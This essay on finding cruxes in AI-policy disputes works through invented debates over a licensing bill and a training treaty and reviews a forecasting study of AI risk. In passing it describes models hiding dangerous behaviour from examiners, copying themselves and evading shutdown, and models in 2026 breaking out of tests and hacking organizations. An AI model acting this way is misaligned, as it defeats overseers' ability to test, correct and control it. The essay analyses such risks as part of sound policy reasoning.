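Elena and Frank have argued for months about how dangerous AI is. Elena puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. Frank puts it at 5% and thinks science fiction has inflated her estimate. Elena then asks whether he would support the bill if he also put the chance at 20%.

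Frank says no. "I'd sleep worse," he says, "but I'd still think your examiners would miss it." He thinks a really dangerous model would notice the test and behave, and that by the time they tested it, the company would have been using it internally for months. He guesses that licensing would remove about 4% of the risk, however large that risk is. Elena is surprised. She has been assuming 30%, because she expects most dangerous models to be too clumsy to hide anything.

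Frank asks in turn whether she would drop the bill if the danger were only 5%. She wouldn't. Then he asks whether she would drop it if she agreed with him about the examiners, and she takes longer to answer. "Then it's a lot of paperwork for nothing," she says. "Yes, I'd drop it."

They mostly agree on the other premises. Both think the law would add half a percentage point of risk by pushing some work abroad, and would cost 0.5% of what a catastrophe would. Neither doubts the legislature's authority, and neither knows of a better bill that could pass. They can use the earlier inequality to work out at what point each verdict would change.

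| | Elena | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of catastrophe without the law** | 20% | 5% |
| **Share of that risk licensing would remove** | 30% | 4% |
| **Verdict** | Supports | Opposes |
| **Verdict with the other's estimate of the danger** | Supports | Opposes |
| **Verdict with the other's estimate of effectiveness** | Opposes | Supports |
| **Break-even point for the danger** | 3.3% | 25% |
| **Break-even point for effectiveness** | 5% | 20% |

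Months of arguing about the danger did not help Elena and Frank decide on this bill. To change Frank's verdict, Elena would have had to raise his estimate of the danger above 25%, which is higher than her own. To change hers, Frank would have had to lower her estimate below 3.3%, which is lower than his. The bill's effectiveness, by contrast, is a double crux, meaning that either of them would change their verdict if they came to agree with the other about it.

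The remaining dispute is mostly about a question of fact, whether examiners can catch a model that is hiding something. Elena suggests an experiment in which a lab trains some models to conceal dangerous behavior, mixes them with ordinary ones, and sees how many of the deceptive models the examiners find. Frank says that if they found three quarters, he would raise his estimate of the law's effectiveness above 20%. Elena says that if they found fewer than one in ten, she would lower hers below 5%. A result in between might not change either estimate.

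They could also change the bill to require a license before a company uses a model internally. That would answer part of Frank's objection but cost more, so they would have to go through the questions again.

Suppose, though, that Frank rejected the experiment because he expected the lab to plant easy cases. The dispute would then be about whether to trust the lab. Running the experiment again would not help, but having a university choose the models might.

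### When the dispute is about the danger

Gita and Hugh disagree about a treaty that would stop everyone in the world from training more powerful models. They agree that it would remove 60% of the risk from AI, add one percentage point of risk by making war more likely, and do 2% as much harm as a catastrophe, mostly by slowing medical progress. But Gita puts the risk from AI at 25%, and Hugh puts it at 1%.

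When Gita asks her question, Hugh says he would sign the treaty if he accepted her estimate of the risk, and she would reject it if she accepted his. They share a break-even point of 5%, but their estimates fall on opposite sides of it, so their dispute is about risk. Better evidence about whether the treaty would work would help them little. Gita doesn't need to persuade Hugh that the risk is 25%, only that it is above 5%.

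She now has to find out why he thinks the danger is so small by looking for cruxes about the danger itself. In 2023 a group of forecasters and AI experts spent eight weeks searching for them.

### An eight-week search for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, organized the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the 22 participants. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them. The eleven "skeptics" were two domain experts and nine superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, usually over a year or two. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on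 the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The participants all estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The definition is narrower than many people's because it excludes a permanent tyranny over billions of people. During the study, the median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among skeptics.

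Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end, each side's summary of the other's best arguments was similar to the other side's own. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that a deeper kind of understanding may take longer than eight weeks.

Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about whether an event would happen by 2030. The participants then made forecasts on a few dozen. The researchers ranked the questions using two measures, which are easiest to explain with Gita and Hugh.

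The value of information is how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their estimate. Suppose the question is whether some AI will escape its developer's control by 2030. Gita thinks the chance of an escape is 50%. If one happens, she will raise her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 40%, and if none does, she will lower it to 10%. Her estimate changes by 15 points either way, so the value of information for her is 15 points. Hugh thinks the chance of an escape is only 10%. An escape would raise his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 5.5%, and no escape would lower it to 0.5%. He expects an average change of 0.9 points.

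Value of discrimination is how much the answer should shrink the gap between two people. Gita and Hugh are now 24 points apart.

- If an AI escapes, they will be 34.5 points apart (40% against 5.5%).
- If none escapes, they will be 9.5 points apart (10% against 0.5%).
- To weight these outcomes, combine their odds. Hers are 1 to 1 and his are 1 to 9, and the geometric mean is 1 to 3, a 25% chance of an escape.
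- The expected gap is therefore 0.25 × 34.5 + 0.75 × 9.5, or about 16 points, so the question has a value of discrimination of about 8 points.

(The researchers did their main calculations on a logarithmic scale, because they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.)

A shocking event can have a low value of information if nobody expects it. The median skeptic would have raised their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if AIs killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, but gave such incidents only about a 0.2% chance. Some popular topics had no value of information for the median person in either group, such as whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year through 2030.

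The best question for bringing the groups closer together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the real world. For the median pair of a skeptic and a concerned participant, learning the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

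This small convergence would come from the concerned participant becoming a little less worried if 2030 passed without METR finding these abilities. If METR did find them, the pair would end up about 30 points further apart, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the skeptic only slightly more.

It was also hard to find questions that mattered to both sides. The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment, while the skeptics cared about lethal technology and about AIs actually seizing power. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds by 2030. If three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered that question wouldn't change their estimates at all.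 One explained that these researchers think so differently that a skeptic who isn't persuaded by their views now shouldn't be persuaded by a change in those views. So the apparent dispute about facts was partly about whose judgment to trust.

### How the two groups came closer

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

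Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in people's well-being. Widening the definition and lengthening the period both reduced the disagreement.

| Question | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential catastrophe by 2100** | 20% | 0.12% |
| **Any of the bad outcomes by 2100** | 35% | 7.6% |
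| **Any of the bad outcomes in the next thousand years** | 40% | 30% |

The gap shrinks from a factor of more than 150 to less than 5, and then almost disappears. Most of the skeptics therefore do think AI is dangerous.

The remaining differences went beyond AI. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They also put more weight on arguments with many steps. One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggested that this was unavoidable, because people who predict a break with the past need a theory, while those who don't can point to the record. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong.

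### What the study says about policy

The project studied why participants disagreed about risk. It did not ask whether they would support a licensing law or a treaty, so the estimates of 20% and 0.12% don't show who favored regulation. One skeptic thought the policy response to the risk of AI killing 60% of humanity should be the same whether the chance was 1% or 25%, because both were "too damn high". In the invented example of Carla's reporting rule, the break-even point was a danger of 0.1%, so the median skeptic, at 0.12%, would only just support the rule if he shared Carla's other estimates.

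A few of the candidate cruxes did mention policy. For instance, the median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, and the median skeptic gave 10%. Neither would have changed their estimate of catastrophe if they learned that it had done so. They may still have thought testing was useful. Most participants seem to have answered by imagining the whole world in which the law existed, and a government might pass such a law because AI had become more frightening. The protection from the law could then offset the added danger that prompted it, so we can't infer from these answers how much risk a testing law would remove.

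The forecasts of AI's progress have since proved too slow. In the institute's 2022 tournament, where it found its skeptics, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that September showed that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI later achieved.

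It is less clear how much this should change anyone's estimate of the danger. The skeptics already expected very capable AI this century, and mainly doubted that it would want to kill everyone or be able to. But they also argued that 2100 was too soon for AI that dangerous, and that argument is now much weaker. The median skeptic's 1% forecast on the METR question, which stays open until the end of 2030, looks too low. The models that broke out of tests and hacked outside organizations in 2026 showed some of the necessary skills, though a model would also have to acquire resources and evade shutdown.

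Other surprises were not cruxes. The concerned participants gave a median 10% chance that AI would solve novel math problems by 2030, and the skeptics gave 20%. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, but both groups had said beforehand that such a success would hardly change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe, so people can be badly wrong about AI and still have no reason to change their minds about a law.

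### Shared goals in strategy debates

Arguments about national strategy are even harder to take apart, because each strategy combines many policies. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a RAND paper, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) want to turn polarized debates into work on concrete strategies. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation of the paper at Fudan University, describes two opposing camps, one that insists on rapid progress and one that sees AI as an existential threat.

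RAND argues that both camps need a way for humans to live alongside AI while keeping meaningful control over their own future, and enough stability between rival powers to develop one. Neither is possible without the other. According to Yuan, the paper finds this common ground even between Washington and Beijing, since neither wants to lose the power to decide its own future.

This is probably true and a good example of Dryzek's metaconsensus. But the agreement is about goals, and the short argument for regulation failed because a goal doesn't determine which regime to adopt. A supporter of MIRI's treaty would say that only a halt preserves self-determination, while a supporter of a national project would say that only winning does. They would still need to choose one policy and ask each other what would change their verdicts. The shared goal also doesn't specify whose self-determination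 matters, since a government can keep its own while taking away its citizens'.

Another RAND project comes closer to the procedure's third step. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on the "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants all face the same imaginary crisis and discuss it with a simulated national security adviser. The shared scenario removes some of the disagreement about what is happening. If participants still recommend different responses, they can look for the reason in the other premises, or in what they think the crisis will lead to.

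### Where the procedure can fail

People don't always know their own cruxes. CFAR found that on some topics a person's position soon feels too basic to break down, and that asking for predictions can work better than asking "why?" Other people sincerely name the wrong crux. Because of solution aversion, someone who hates licensing may have talked himself into a low estimate of the danger. He will say the danger is his crux, but if the evidence of danger grew, he would find another objection. One way to check is to ask him for his estimate again while discussing a remedy he likes, such as prizes for safety research. His estimate should stay the same, because the danger without any new policy is the same in both conversations.

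Changing one belief at a time can also fail to find the root of a dispute. Suppose Frank had put the danger at 2% instead of 5%. Neither Elena's estimate of the danger nor her estimate of the law's effectiveness would have changed his verdict alone, but the two together would have. He would have answered no to every question and seemed impossible to persuade. CFAR describes people with something like eight cruxes, any five of which would be enough to change their minds. When every answer is no, it is worth asking about pairs of beliefs.

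Estimates of danger often depend on other beliefs, such as which regulations will pass. One concerned participant in the forecasting project lowered their estimate from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about the regulation that Europe and the United States would probably adopt. That is a sensible forecast, but deciding whether to adopt the regulation requires an estimate of the danger without it. If Elena assumed the licensing law would pass, she would report a danger of about 14% instead of 20%. Anyone who then applied her 30% reduction to the 14% would count the law's benefit twice and conclude that it removes only about four percentage points of risk, when she thinks it removes six.

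A person's numerical estimate of the danger also may not show which catastrophe they have in mind. Elena might be thinking mostly of terrorists who use AI to design a virus, which examiners can test for, while Frank is thinking of an AI that deceives its makers. If he adopted her whole picture of the danger, he would probably have more confidence in the examiners too. So when she asks whether he would change his mind if he shared her estimate, she should say whether she means only the number or her whole picture.

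The method needs some good faith. CFAR warns that asking a hostile opponent for the reasons behind his beliefs can sound like a trap, and a lobbyist whose job is to oppose a bill has no crux to reveal. The method was easier to use for the 2025 joint essay on AI's future because everyone writing it wanted to know where they disagreed. A legislator who suspects bad faith can still offer an amendment that removes the stated objection. If her opponent raises a new objection each time, he may be acting in bad faith, or the bill may have many faults.

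Finally, evidence may not end the dispute even when everyone is sincere. In *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004), the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz argued that more research can deepen a conflict over values, because the world is complicated enough for different fields to produce different but sound facts, and each side can choose the ones that suit it. In the controversy over genetically modified crops, molecular biologists and ecologists asked different questions and reached different views of the risk, and more studies gave both sides more to cite. Sarewitz thought people should first argue openly about their values, then ask scientists to help with the goals they had chosen.

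The same could easily happen with AI. Safety researchers will keep finding models that deceive people in tests, and economists will keep finding that companies adopt AI slowly. Both can be right. But a person who mainly fears extinction will remember the deception, while a person who mainly fears missing a cure for cancer will remember more reassuring findings. Still, a dispute can survive a lot of evidence without being about values. The forecasters argued for eight weeks about a factual question, using an agreed definition, and hardly changed their minds.

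Stating break-even points in advance makes it harder to claim afterward that one's position depended on a different fact. Frank has said he would change his estimate if the examiners found three quarters of the planted models. If they find 80% and he immediately raises a different objection, Elena will know that the examiners' ability to find the models was not his crux.
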